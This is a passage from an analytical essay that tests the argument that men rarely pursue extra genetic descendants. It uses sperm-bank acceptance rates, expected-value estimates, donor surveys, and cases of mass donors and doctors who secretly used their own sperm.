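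Cryos asks donors to sign a separate consent form for each country, so a donor can also limit how widely it distributes his sperm. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would sign them all. The proportion of donors who do so would be a useful figure for this debate, since signing another form takes almost no effort.

### What one application is worth

A man with a 4 per cent chance of acceptance, and 25 children if the bank accepts him, can expect one child from applying. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* reaches the same answer by another route, guessing at a chance somewhat below 10 per cent and ten children per donor, and finds it discouraging. The estimate is sensitive to both inputs:

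| Chance of acceptance | If donors average 10 children | If donors average 25 children |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (all US applicants to Cryos) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4% (all applicants) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7% (all Danish applicants) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 14% (a man who never withdraws, at best) | 1.4 | 3.4 |

One expected child is far fewer than the ten assumed in the earlier illustration, and for an American the expected yield may be only a fraction of a child, which supports the sceptic's reply. But the expected burden is also smaller, because it comes in stages. A man the bank rejects on his first sample loses an afternoon. Only the men it accepts, who are also the ones who get the children, have to come in every week for a year.

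Let s be the burden of applying and screening, C the burden of donating once accepted, p the chance of acceptance and k the number of children a donor has. The expected burden is then s + pC and the expected number of children is pk. A man who declines therefore values each extra child at no more than

(s + pC) / pk.

Suppose the form, the first sample and the questionnaire take five hours, and a year of weekly visits takes a hundred. A man with a 4 per cent chance of success, and 25 children if he succeeds, would on average spend nine hours and have one child. If he declines, he values an extra genetic child at no more than nine hours of his time. For the persistent man with a 14 per cent chance, the limit is about five and a half hours. For an American with a 1 per cent chance and only ten children if he succeeds, it is 60 hours, which is less than people routinely spend choosing a kitchen.

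Besides the hours involved, a man may dread the abstinence, the awkward conversation with his girlfriend or the smell of the clinic. If these feelings make donating ten times as burdensome, so that C is worth a thousand hours, the limit in the 4 per cent case rises from nine hours to 45, which is still small compared with what people do for children they raise. Low acceptance rates and a demanding year of visits weaken the sperm-bank argument, but not enough to make it plausible that men give much weight to having extra genetic children.

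Unease about the children is harder to deal with. A man may think it wrong to father a child and leave it to strangers, or may worry about what he would owe to 25 people who might one day write to him. Unlike the tedium of the visits, this unease grows with every child, so a high yield does not reduce it per child. He could want his genes to spread and still decline to donate, because each additional child would bring as much worry as satisfaction. Clinic records show only the net result of the two feelings. That is enough to support the middle conclusion, that men give genetic fitness little weight beside their other aims, but not the strong conclusion, that they do not value it at all.

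### What would happen if most men applied

The expected yield of one child per application holds only while few men apply, because the number of children that women and couples want to conceive with donor sperm does not rise when more men offer to donate.

Let B be the number of births from donor sperm and A the number of applicants. If banks use D donors, an applicant's chance of acceptance is D/A and each donor has B/D children on average. The expected number of children per applicant is therefore

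(D/A) × (B/D) = B/A.

The number of donors cancels out, so family limits and strict screening do not affect the average. A limit of 15 families instead of 75 would let more men donate, but each would have fewer children. The lower limit would matter to men as a group only if it changed the total number of births or discouraged some of them from applying.

The average number of children per donor would fall sharply if many more men applied. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* (O'Reilly, Bowen and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 7,866 Canadian women wanted donor sperm and that Canada had 4,307,710 men aged 21 to 40. If all these men applied and each request led to one birth, they would average 0.0018 children each, or about one child for every 550 men. Even if the same demand recurred every year for twenty years, each man's expected gain would be under 0.04 of a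 child. A single man applying today can reasonably hope for one child, but men as a whole could not raise their fitness much by donating.

The small number of donors is therefore no evidence about what men want. CNews reports that only 627 men donated sperm in France in 2023. If every Frenchman longed to donate, the number might be a little higher because clinics would have all the donors they needed, but it would still be a tiny proportion of men. A strong and common desire for descendants would instead affect how many men apply and what they will accept in return.

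Suppose that applying takes a man one day and that he would give thirty days of his time for an extra child. He should apply as long as he can expect more than a thirtieth of a child from it. If most men felt this way and knew the odds, applications would rise until there were about thirty applicants for every birth. Cryos, which pays its donors, had 11,712 applicants. If its 444 accepted donors go on to have 25 children each, they will father about 11,100, which is roughly one applicant for every birth.

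With thirty applicants per birth, many men would offer money for a place, though the banks might not take it. A man who had paid to become a donor would have a reason to hide a family history of Huntington's disease, and a bank that sold places to the highest bidder would soon attract bad publicity. The absence of an entrance fee is therefore weaker evidence than the payment of donors. But a bank with a long queue could stop paying donors, and a commercial bank would have every reason to do so. CNews reports that a half-millilitre vial from Cryos costs between €100 and €1,000.

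### Queues and shortages

Clinics in several countries report a shortage of sperm donors. The University of Sheffield's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors*, a press release on the Cryos study, states that the UK relies heavily on sperm imported from the United States and Denmark. A 2014 study cited by ESHRE found that 63 per cent of donor-sperm inseminations in Belgium used Danish imports. ESHRE expects lower limits on families per donor to cause longer waits and higher prices unless recruitment rises quickly, and to lead more people to private donors. The Nordic National Ethics Councils answer that countries could recruit more donors at home. Neither body would need to worry about supply if clinics had thousands of suitable men waiting, although screening extra donors would still cost money.

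Darroch (2026), in *Fertility clinics used sperm from dozens of men over age limit*, reports that clinics and sperm banks in the Netherlands knowingly accepted donors over 45, the legal maximum since 1992, including some who were 11 years over the limit. At least 700 women had children by these men. A shortage of donors could explain this, but so could clinics' reluctance to lose reliable ones.

The clearest figures come from Canada, which tightened its screening rules in 2000 and made it a crime to pay donors in 2004. O'Reilly and colleagues quote an estimate that the country had about 85 to 100 donors before 2000 and 30 to 50 afterwards. Because the two changes came so close together, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the payment ban. O'Reilly and colleagues then modelled a programme of unpaid donors. They assumed that a quarter of eligible men would know of it, that 15 per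 cent of those would be willing, that 3 per cent of the willing would turn up, and that 1.3 per cent of those who turned up would pass. This gave 63 donors for the whole country, which needed 315 at 25 births per donor.

Some of these inputs are guesses, and the pass rate comes from a clinic that accepted one man out of 78. But the model can also be run backwards to estimate how many men would have to come forward. At that pass rate, Canada would find its 315 donors if about 24,500 men did so, which is fewer than six in every thousand men of eligible age. In the most optimistic version, 296,155 men came forward and the country had twelve times the donors it needed. So even among the keenest 1 per cent of men, too few will donate without pay to meet a small demand. This may be partly because three-quarters of the men in the main version of the model had never heard of the programme.

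In Denmark, by contrast, a surge of donors had let Cryos become choosier, according to Schou, who said the bank had more redheads than its customers wanted. In 2018 and 2019 it put 112 Danish applicants on a waiting list. The list was short for a two-year period, and the men on it were waiting for work that paid about €65 a sample. France does not pay donors and still found 627, so some men will donate without a fee. Many of them want to help childless couples, and in interviews by Thirup and colleagues, nine of 19 rejected applicants gave passing on their genes as a primary motive.

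Almeling found that in the United States, hundreds of would-be egg donors were listed on agency websites but unused, while suitable sperm donors were scarce. Donating eggs is a harder procedure, and each egg donor can supply only a few families, so anyone who wanted descendants would much rather donate sperm. Yet the surplus was of egg donors, who could earn more than $5,000 at a time, compared with $50 to $75 for a sperm sample.

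### Infertile men and sperm injection

The same clinics also have evidence for the opposite conclusion. Until the early 1990s, a couple in which the man had very few working sperm could do little except use a donor's. Doctors then introduced intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which a technician injects a single sperm into an egg. With ICSI, such a man could be the genetic father of his wife's child.

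ICSI is much harder than donor insemination, which can be as simple as placing thawed sperm in the womb at the right time of the month. For ICSI, the woman takes hormones to ripen several eggs, a doctor collects them with a needle, and the couple may have to start again if no embryo implants. ICSI also usually costs far more. If couples cared only about having a baby to raise, most would presumably choose donor insemination.

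O'Reilly and colleagues report that the vast majority of heterosexual couples with male infertility now choose options other than donor sperm, most commonly ICSI, or else insemination with the husband's own sperm. Single women and lesbian couples, who have no male partner, have become the main customers for donor sperm. In the Canadian estimate they account for 71 per cent of demand. Heterosexual couples account for 2,260 requests, out of about 128,000 couples in which the man is infertile. The 71 per cent and 2,260 figures are uncertain, because O'Reilly and colleagues had no Canadian data on demand and relied for both on the mix of patients at one Belgian clinic.

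So people will go to great trouble to have a child who is genetically the father's, which is hard to explain if men are indifferent to genetic descent. Couples may have other motives as well. They may want a child who looks like both of them, or want to avoid explaining a donor's part in the family, and the wife may want her husband's child more than he does. But if neither partner cared about descent for its own sake, it isn't obvious that these motives would be strong enough to outweigh the hormone treatment and the expense.

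ICSI is evidence about how much more a man values a child he will raise if that child is genetically his. It does not show that he would value a genetic child in another family, whom he will never raise and whose value to him is w in the notation above. Nor does it show that men want many descendants, since couples who use it generally have the same one or two children they would have had with a donor. A man can care a great deal that the children he raises are genetically his and still put w close to zero, which would explain both why couples pay clinics for ICSI and why clinics pay donors.

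Men who need ICSI have poor semen and could not pass a sperm bank's first test, so nobody can observe the same man paying for one genetic child and turning down 25. But fertile men also seem to want the children they raise to be genetically theirs. A fertile couple could buy sperm from a donor screened for dozens of inherited diseases for much less than the price of a pram, and hardly any do.

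## Surveys of donors and of men who do not donate

Clinic records show whether a man donated, but they cannot separate his wish for descendants from any unease he feels about having them. Researchers can learn more by asking men whether they would donate under different terms, and why. Men's answers are less reliable than their behavior, but some survey questions can isolate factors that clinic records cannot.

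### Sperm for research and sperm for reproduction

Emond and Scheib (1998), in *Why not donate sperm*, asked one group of men whether they would donate sperm if scientists used it only for research, and another group whether they would donate if doctors used it for insemination. Sixty-seven per cent of the research group said yes, compared with 24 per cent of the insemination group.

Let b be whatever a man gains from donating apart from children, such as the fee, and let c be the burden, as before. He would donate for research if b > c, and for reproduction if b + wn > c. If every man put a positive value w on an extra genetic child, at least as many should have agreed to donate for reproduction as for research, but far fewer did. If the two groups were alike, at least 43 per cent of men (67 minus 24) would donate when no child could result but refuse when one could. Those men put a negative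 value on an extra genetic child.

Some of the gap may come from b and c instead. Men may have expected more visits and more intrusive questions if doctors were going to use the sperm, and some may care more about science than about childless couples. But the reasons the men chose fit the simpler reading. Of the reasons for refusing that Emond and Scheib offered, men most often chose "the knowledge that it might produce children that I may never meet". Of the reasons for donating, they most often chose money and helping a couple in need, and least often "the chance to produce children". A man who wanted to spread his genes would donate in order to produce those children.

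Emond and Scheib discussed their results in terms of the drawbacks of donating and the specificity of male sexual psychology. The second idea is close to Symons's view that men have specific desires rather than a general desire for descendants.

The popular reason for refusing to donate also counts against the view that men are indifferent to genetic descent. A man who is untroubled by the many children he will never meet, but would be troubled if one came from his own sperm, must think the genetic tie matters, perhaps because he thinks it gives him duties. Like the couples who pay for ICSI, he wants the children he raises to be genetically his, and he also wants to raise any child who is genetically his. His concern for descent leads him to have fewer descendants than he could.

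### Men who say they might donate

*Non-donors' attitudes towards sperm donation and their willingness to donate* (2018) surveyed 1,012 male students who had never shown any interest in donating sperm. About 86 per cent had a positive attitude to sperm donation, and 34 per cent would consider donating. The barriers they rated highest were a lack of practical information and the fear that a partner would not agree.

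The first barrier, a lack of practical information, is probably not a serious problem for the sperm-bank argument, even though the argument assumes that men know about donation. The information is easy to get, and students who want a visa or a summer job find out how to apply. A man who has never looked up the nearest sperm bank probably has little interest in donating. The second barrier is more serious, since a man who fears losing his girlfriend may refuse even if w is large.

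*Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, an Austrian survey, found that 39 per cent of men were willing to donate sperm and 17 per cent of women were willing to donate eggs. Passing on their genes and raising their self-esteem mattered more to willing people than to doubtful ones, while helping others mattered more to the doubtful. Passing on their genes also mattered more to men than to women. So some men seem to be attracted by the prospect of having genetic descendants outside their own family, and they are more open to donating than other men.

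Surveys in Portugal and Serbia are less useful here. In *Motivations and Attitudes of Men Towards Sperm Donation*, Areias, Gato and Moura-Ramos (2021) surveyed 282 eligible Portuguese men aged 18 to 40, only six of whom had ever donated. The men gave mostly altruistic reasons for donating. But the questionnaire had only three questions about motives, and Areias and colleagues treat a wish to pass on "good genes" as part of the wish to confirm one's fertility, so the results are a poor guide to how many men wanted descendants. Hedrih and Hedrih (2012) surveyed 303 men in *Attitudes and motives of potential sperm donors in Serbia*. Areias and colleagues cite this study, among others, for the finding that many men would still donate without payment.

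Judging by the Cryos records, few of the men who say they might donate ever will. Saying yes to a researcher takes little effort, and sperm donation sounds like a kind thing to do.

Men may also misjudge or misstate what would make them stop donating. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating* (Graham, Freeman and Jadva, 2019) cites a survey of 43 British donors, over half of whom said they would stop if the law ended donors' anonymity. The law did so in 2005, and after a short dip the number of donors rose quickly. The donors who said they would stop may have done so and been replaced by a different sort of man, but predictions of mass withdrawal based on what donors said were wrong.

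With that caution, the answers about anonymity bear on w. According to Areias and colleagues, half the donors in a Danish survey by Bay and colleagues (2014) would stop if the bank could not assure their anonymity. In a Belgian survey of candidate donors by Thijssen and colleagues (2017), only 26 per cent would donate if the child might learn who they were. Losing anonymity does not reduce the number of descendants a donor has, so these men would forgo donor children to avoid possible contact with them. If they mean it, they give genetic fitness little weight compared with their privacy, which is the middle conclusion.

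### What donors give as their reasons

The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Sperm donation or compensation* (2014), a commentary that calls for an end to payment, reports that 78 per cent of donors wanted to help families, 61 per cent wanted money and 41 per cent wanted to pass on their genes. It took these figures from an article in The Daily Beast, but they originated in a survey of 164 former donors, most of them apparently American, in *Semen donors who are open to contact with their offspring* (Daniels, Kramer and Perez-y-Perez, 2012). The donors were recruited mainly through the Donor Sibling Registry, a website that connects donors, donor-conceived people and their families.

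The percentages are correct, but the short wording of the third answer omits a condition. Daniels and colleagues gave the men three reasons for donating and let them tick as many as they liked. The option about genes began "Knowing that I might not have children" and went on to describe donation as a way for the donor to pass on his genes. The short wording sounds like a wish for more descendants, but the full option describes a kind of insurance for a man who may otherwise have none. A man could tick it and be satisfied with one child, while a man who expected a large family and also wanted fifty donor children had no option that fitted him.

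The sample was also unusual. Fewer than 1,000 of the registry's 26,000 members were sperm donors at the time. Of the donors who answered, 97 per cent had thought about their offspring and 94 per cent were open to contact with them. A man who donated only for the money and has not thought about it since has no reason to join such a registry, so 41 per cent is probably too high for American donors in general.

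Researchers in Britain have asked donors to rate each motive from 1, "not at all important", to 5, "very important". Graham and colleagues surveyed 168 men who had donated through the London Sperm Bank. Freeman, Jadva and colleagues (2016), in *Online sperm donation*, surveyed 383 men who had registered as donors on Pride Angel, a website where donors and recipients find one another without a clinic. Seventy of the 383 had fathered at least one child through the site, and Graham and colleagues compared these 70 with the London donors. The median ratings were:

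| Motive | London Sperm Bank donors (168) | Men registered on Pride Angel (383) | Those with children through Pride Angel (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to help others | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Passing on my genes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Having children, or procreating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Confirming my own fertility | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In every group of donors, passing on their genes comes out ahead of money as a motive, which the sperm-bank argument alone would not lead us to expect. However, men who want descendants are presumably more likely to become donors. Emond and Scheib questioned potential donors and found that the chance to produce children came last among their motives.

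Ratings also let a man call everything important. He can give 5 to helping others, 4 to his genes and 4 to checking his fertility without choosing between them. A 4 therefore does not show what he would give up for an extra child, which is what the middle conclusion is about.

A systematic review by Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), as Graham and colleagues summarise it, found the same mixture of motives in earlier studies of donors: altruism, money, procreation and confirmation of fertility. The mixture varies with who is answering and when. In *The personality and motivation of semen donors*, a psychologist interviewed 17 candidates, and payment motivated 71 per cent of them. Lui and Weaver (1996), in *Ethics and Society*, compared 97 student donors with 56 students and 44 fathers who did not donate, and found that the donors were more likely to think money important. In *Experiences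 and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, men who had donated more than ten years earlier remembered donating as an easy student job that also helped infertile couples, and one liked being able to drop in, collect his money "and not spend a thought more on it".

That last remark would be very strange from someone who had just done more for his genetic fitness than most men do in a lifetime. It is also a memory at least ten years old, and men who have since become fathers may remember themselves as more careless than they were. But men with fresher memories said similar things. Of the 19 rejected applicants whom Thirup and colleagues interviewed, nine had thought hard about donating before they applied. The other ten had decided more spontaneously, which would be unusual for men pursuing something they had wanted for years.

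### Men who pay to donate

Unlike most sperm banks, the website Pride Angel pays donors no fee, and they have to buy credits before they can message recipients. Freeman and colleagues gave their survey respondents ten free credits, worth £10. A man who donates privately in Britain may also be the child's legal father, with a duty to support it, whereas the law protects men who donate through licensed clinics from this responsibility. Several of the online donors surveyed worried about this. The site nevertheless had 5,299 registered sperm donors in early 2014.

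So some men will donate despite a cost and a legal risk. They are evidence against the claim that nobody would donate without a fee, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to count at least some of them among the "handful" who care about propagating their genes. But the site also had 17,367 registered recipients, more than three for every donor, even though it offered men children whom somebody else would raise. Any man with internet access could have joined, and some registered donors lived as far away as India and Australia. If most men wanted extra descendants, donors would have outnumbered recipients.

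Freeman and colleagues also found that 44 per cent of the men preferred to donate by "natural insemination", the site's term for sex. Among heterosexual men the figure was 48 per cent. Recipients seem to have avoided such men, since 94 per cent of the donors who had fathered children had used artificial insemination. A man who wanted descendants and did not care how he got them would offer whatever method recipients preferred. Some of the men who asked for sex may have thought it more likely to work, but others probably joined the site to have sex, as Pinker would predict.

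Other studies suggest that online donors want some relationship. A small Dutch study by Bossema and colleagues (2014), which Freeman and colleagues describe, included five men who had donated informally. The men liked taking part in the process and the prospect of a bond with the recipient and contact with the child. A sperm bank does not offer these things, and none of them increases the number of a man's descendants.

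Stephen Whyte, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), has studied online donors' personalities and attitudes to risk. *What motivates men to donate sperm online?* (Medical Xpress, 2017), a university release, states that the importance men placed on family, friends and the risks of donating had little effect on their motivation. QUT later reported that men who donated only online were more agreeable than those who donated through clinics. This fits the online donors' claim that they want to help. But people usually rate their own agreeableness, and a man who wants to seem kind when explaining his motives will also want to seem kind when describing his personality.

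### What "passing on my genes" can mean

Graham and colleagues warn that donors may have felt obliged to give socially acceptable answers, such as a high rating for helping others. The same pressure should lower ratings for spreading one's genes, because admitting to that motive sounds vain. So the share of donors who want to spread their genes may be higher than the surveys suggest.

The answers count slightly against Alexander, who expected people to deny, when asked, that reproduction was their goal. Many donors accept that it is, at least as one goal among several. He could reply that donors are exceptional, or that "passing on my genes" is not the goal he meant.

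A donor who says he wants to pass on his genes could mean several things. He may want proof that he is fertile, or he may think his genes are good and regard them as a gift to the recipients. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation*, a review of research on donors whom their offspring can identify, lists "spreading one's good genes" as a motive that sperm donors mention more often than egg donors. It also lists donating as a way to have a child in the future, and a man with that motive may hope to meet a grown son or daughter one day. Graham and colleagues point out that "having children" is just as unclear, since some online donors want only a biological connection and others want to help raise the child.

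These men would react differently to having more children. A man who wants proof that he is fertile needs only one child, or a semen test. A man who hopes his donor children will visit him wants a few, and probably not two hundred. A generous man wants as many as there are couples to help, but he would be equally happy if another donor with excellent genes helped them. Only a man who values his genetic fitness for its own sake would want the extra children to exist, want them to be his, and go on wanting more. None of the questions about motives can identify him. The answers count against the strong conclusion only to the extent that some of the men who rated their genes highly are of this kind.

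### How many children donors would accept

Asking donors how many offspring they want is a good way to look for men who value inclusive fitness for itself. Such a man would want no limit on the number of his offspring. He would also be easy to find among donors, because ignorance, lack of access and dislike of clinics have not stopped any of them from donating.

Frith, Tassot and colleagues (2026) summarise three surveys on the question in *ESHRE position paper*, which proposed the European limit of 50 families, and call the evidence scarce and inconclusive. In 2013 Swedish researchers contacted donors five to eight years after they had donated. Of the 88 sperm donors, 2.6 per cent (about two men) thought an unlimited number of offspring acceptable, compared with 15.9 per cent of the 149 egg donors. The egg donors may have been more relaxed because they cannot have hundreds of children.

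In 2014 American researchers surveyed members of the Donor Sibling Registry, including 149 sperm donors. Most members of every group wanted some limit on the number of children per donor, though donors felt less strongly about it than parents and recipients did. The researchers did not ask what the limit should be.

The third survey, in 2020, had very different results. Of 233 active sperm donors in Denmark and the United States, only 18.8 per cent wanted a limit of ten children or fewer, and 48.5 per cent were comfortable with more than 100 or thought the number did not matter. All 233 had received counselling and knew that genetic testing might identify them.

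The Swedish and Danish-American results are hard to compare. Sweden's limit is low, so its donors had probably come to see a small number as normal. The men in the 2020 survey were still donating, so the survey excluded anyone who had grown uneasy and stopped. Accepting more than 100 children is also less extreme than accepting no limit.

Nearly half of active donors don't mind how many donor children they have. This weakens the suggestion that men would pursue genetic fitness if unease didn't hold them back, at least among men who already donate. But it doesn't show that donors want many children. A man who valued his genetic fitness would never say that the number does not matter. The figure combines "comfortable with more than 100" with "does not matter", so it doesn't separate men who long for hundreds of descendants from men who are indifferent to them. Researchers asked what donors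 would tolerate because they wanted to advise on limits. To learn what donors want, they could ask whether a man would give up part of his fee for a bank to sell his sperm in ten more countries.

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would want to know how many children he had, but not all donors say they do. Half of the Belgian candidates said they would like to know how many children their sperm had produced, and most of the Danish donors did too. Of the 70 men with children through Pride Angel, eight did not know how many they had, though a clinic or recipient might have refused to tell them. The total worries some donors who do know it. One man surveyed by Daniels and colleagues called the prospect of staying in touch with more than 60 children and their parents "daunting".

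Graham and colleagues asked British donors whether the number of children from any one donor should be limited. At the London Sperm Bank, 41 per cent said yes, 37 per cent said no and the rest were unsure. The Pride Angel donors gave similar answers. Because the question was about donors in general, a man who said yes would not necessarily refuse to have more children himself. Since demand is limited, a man competing to spread his genes would favour a strict limit for other donors. Probably few respondents had this in mind.

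The London donors had passed the screening, knew how donation worked and gave passing on their genes a median rating of 4 out of 5. A bank donor who reaches the British limit of ten families can still have more children by donating abroad or privately, but only four of the 168 had donated anywhere else. Some would have been put off by the legal risks, and others may have felt that ten families was plenty. The 70 Pride Angel donors also gave passing on their genes a median rating of 4, but 62 of them had made other donations, most through Pride Angel itself or similar websites, and some through clinics or to friends. Because the two groups gave the same rating but behaved quite differently when they had the chance to donate again, the rating is a poor measure of how much either group wanted more descendants.

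## Men who have sought very large numbers of children

Some men have had hundreds of children by donating sperm or paying surrogates, and critics of the sperm-bank argument can cite them as men who want to spread their genes. A few clear cases would disprove the claim that no man wants this.

Such cases are harder to interpret than refusals. A refusal to donate sets an upper limit on w, the value a man places on an extra genetic child. A donation shows only that b + wn > c, where b, his gain apart from children, may include gratitude or the pleasure of outdoing other donors. The lower limit on w is therefore (c − b)/n, which is zero or less if b alone made donating worth the trouble. A large number of children is also evidence about a man's wishes only if he helped bring that number about, and some men did not.

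### Donors who did not choose their numbers

The Danish donor with at least 197 children, investigated by European public broadcasters in the EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), is the clearest case. He began donating in Copenhagen in 2005 as a student, under the alias "Kjeld". He passed all the medical tests, but they could not detect a cancer-related mutation present in only a minority of his sperm cells. The European Sperm Bank sold his sperm until 2023. Danish clinics used it to conceive 99 children, about half of them with women who had travelled from abroad. Treatment in Spain led to another 35 children and treatment in Belgium to 53. In Belgium, 38 women had his children despite a limit of six families. The bank admitted that clinics in some countries had exceeded the limits, and attributed this partly to poor reporting by clinics, weak systems and patients' travel.

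The bank would have sold Kjeld's samples to the same 67 clinics if he had donated only for the money and never thought about children. His 197 children therefore reflect how widely the bank sold his sperm, and his decision to donate is no better evidence of a wish for descendants than any other student donor's. The bank's prices also favoured using the same donor for many families. Ten straws cost just over €6,000 from a donor with no family limit, and at least €39,000 from a donor reserved for one family. A geneticist who wants tighter rules told the EBU that the donor had done nothing wrong.

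In 2025, a new Dutch national register reaching back to 2004 revealed at least 85 men with more than 25 donor children each, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *At least 85 mass sperm donors discovered in the Netherlands*. The same caution applies here, because some of these men may not have sought so many children. Some clinics had deliberately used a man's sperm more than 25 times without telling him or the mothers, and clinics had passed sperm to one another without the donor's knowledge, according to Dutch News' *At least 85 mass donors implicated in fertility clinic scandal* (2025). Donors could also register at several clinics at once, so others among the 85 may have sought their large numbers.

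One commercial clinic in Leiderdorp accounts for many of the cases. NL Times (2026) reports that it deliberately used the sperm of at least 36 men for more than 25 children each. In total, these men had at least 1,200 children with nearly 1,000 women, an average of about 33 children and 27 women per man. The clinic told the Dutch gynaecologists' association, the NVOG, that its contracts with donors and parents had set a maximum of 25 families, whereas the guideline set a maximum of 25 children. The averages roughly fit this explanation, under which the men had agreed to a fairly large number of children and got slightly more.

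In the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), a letter to parliament, the responsible minister distinguished a small group of men who had knowingly donated at several banks in order to have many offspring from the many others who had become mass donors without knowing it. Some of the latter find the term "mass donor" needlessly hurtful. A man who wanted hundreds of descendants would presumably have welcomed the news that he was a mass donor, though he might still have disliked the term.

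### Jonathan Meijer

Jonathan Meijer, a former teacher from The Hague, clearly belongs to the small group. The fullest account of what he did is *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), the summons in a court case brought against him by Stichting Donorkind, a Dutch foundation for donor-conceived people. It presents the foundation's side, but much of it consists of Meijer's own messages and interviews.

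Meijer began donating in 2007. By 2017 he had at least 102 children through 11 Dutch clinics, although each clinic made donors promise that they were not donating anywhere else. When he finished at one clinic, he went to the next. He told a newspaper that clinics often didn't ask whether he was donating elsewhere, and that if they did, he said no. He admitted that they would not have chosen him if he had been completely honest.

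He also donated to the Danish bank Cryos under the name "Ruud", travelling to Copenhagen for four days a month. Meanwhile he offered to donate directly to women on at least eight websites and in 14 Facebook groups, two of which he ran. He usually met a woman at her home or in a hotel around the time she was ovulating, and she inseminated herself. The women paid for his travel and a test for sexually transmitted infections.

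Nobody knows how many children Meijer has. In February 2021 he said he had 250, and that he knew the exact number because he recorded every birth. He said 275 in March, 350 in June, and later 550. He averaged about 35 children a year, so 100 births in four months is very unlikely, and at least one of these counts was probably false. The foundation calculated that he could have about 450 children through Cryos alone, based on 200 donations, 15 straws per donation and a 15 per cent success rate. This assumes that customers bought and used every straw. Meijer's own guess for Cryos was 40 to 50.

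In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. The judges put the number of his children at between 500 and 600, according to Interaksyon's *Father of hundreds gets sperm donation ban from Dutch court* (2023). They also told him to write to clinics abroad and ask them to destroy his sperm, except for doses reserved for families who already had a child by him.

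Meijer told the newspaper de Volkskrant that he donated because it was good to do something for other people and because he liked the idea of the children and parents meeting as one large family. He also agreed that the urge to reproduce played a part, and thought that all donors liked the idea of having more offspring. These reasons would lead to different behaviour, so we can compare them with what he did.

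Money and sex explain little of his behavior, since the women he met online paid only his expenses and he usually didn't have sex with them. Kindness explains more, since Dutch clinics were short of donors and many women were glad to have his help. But he lied to these women about how many families he meant to help, which mattered greatly to them. When one mother asked him in December 2010, he said five. If he had wanted only to help, he would have told her the truth and let her choose another donor.

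The wish for a large family also fits his behaviour, but only in part. According to Stichting Donorkind's second summons, *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025), he keeps a folder of photographs of his donor children and says he wants to meet them all. But he could have had plenty of visits with twenty children, and seeing 550 once a year would take three visits every two days. In a 2024 video he said that having so many made donating easier, because with only a few he would have lain awake missing them. He also broke off contact with children whose mothers criticised him. So he seems to have wanted the children to exist even when he would have little to do with them.

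Status is the hardest rival motive to rule out. De Volkskrant reported that mass donors compete over who can father the most children. According to the 2023 summons, Meijer hinted that he would donate more if the media took an interest. In 2024 he spoke as the biological father of more than 500 children at a Swiss event about falling birth rates. This would fit the suspicion in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such men mainly want to beat the competition, and might compete just as hard over children without DNA if those became common. But Meijer hid his numbers from clinics and recipients for about ten years, so any admiration he got for them then could have come only from the few people who knew, such as other mass donors.

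In March 2021 he said he would consider stopping only if he found a partner, but according to the foundation he had already been in a relationship since the previous summer, and he was still donating that December.

Meijer's videos come closer to a concern with genes as such. In them he recommends living in a tribe, which he defines as people who are related by blood and "share the same DNA", and he advises viewers to look for a spouse who resembles them. Yet he calls evolution a fable, and he told a Swiss magazine that creating new life is God's will. Skipr, a Dutch health-care news site, reported that when the foundation later asked a court to ban several kinds of statement from his videos, the judge refused to stop him from airing his distrust of evolution. Inclusive fitness can hardly be his explicit goal under that name. But he could want many blood relatives without having a theory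 of why, just as people wanted descendants long before Darwin.

Meijer's trips to Copenhagen give a rough idea of how much he wanted children. He spent four days a month there for about four years, or nearly 200 days. That is more than four days per child if his own estimate of 40 to 50 children is right, and less than half a day if the foundation's is. Cryos paid donors about €70 a sample, which was hardly worth the trip unless the bank also covered his travel. By the earlier calculation, a man who doesn't bother to apply to a bank values an extra child at no more than about nine hours of his time. If Meijer's own estimate is nearer the truth, he was willing to spend several times that.

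Competition with other donors might explain Meijer's behaviour, so I don't think it proves that he values descendants for their own sake.

 

He is still the best-documented candidate. He lied, travelled and risked public disgrace to have more genetic children, most of whom he could never know well. His case also shows how many children one donor could have. The earlier calculations assumed 10 or 25, but a man willing to deceive clinics could have had hundreds. Most men would strongly object to the lying, which would have given them a good reason not to copy him.

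### Doctors who used their own sperm

A few doctors, including the Americans Cecil Jacobson and Donald Cline, have secretly inseminated patients with their own sperm, the "reverse embezzlement" that Pinker joked about. Jan Karbaat, who directed a Dutch sperm bank, was accused of doing the same. He denied every accusation in 2016 and died in April 2017. That summer a court in Rotterdam allowed 14 donor-conceived people and their parents to have his belongings tested for DNA. Press reports released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport mention a DNA match involving 19 children, and according to one, he had most probably inseminated dozens of women with his own sperm.

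A doctor who secretly uses his own sperm gets no admiration for it and no contact with the children as their father, which rules out some of the motives that complicate Meijer's case. The patient may be grateful for her treatment, but she would be just as grateful if he had used a donor's sperm.

Convenience is a plausible motive for a doctor to use his own sperm. A patient can conceive on only a few days each month, and a donor may fail to turn up on one of those days. By substituting his own sperm, the doctor keeps the appointment and his fee, and he may tell himself that the patient will be happy with the result. Other doctors may have enjoyed the power this gave them over their patients. To distinguish these motives from a wish for descendants, we would need to know whether the doctor used his own sperm even when suitable donor samples were available, and whether he kept track of the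 births. The reports on Karbaat do not settle either point.

How often doctors substituted their own sperm matters more than how common mass donation is, because each extra child took these doctors almost no effort. If DNA tests showed that one in ten such doctors had done it, and convenience could not explain most of the cases, this would be a problem for the sperm-bank argument. Nobody has a reliable rate, since many cases have probably gone undetected and the number of doctors who had the opportunity is unknown.

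### Rich men and surrogacy

A rich man can have a great many children without deceiving anyone. He can donate sperm, as Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, says he has done, or pay surrogates to bear children whom he will legally acknowledge.

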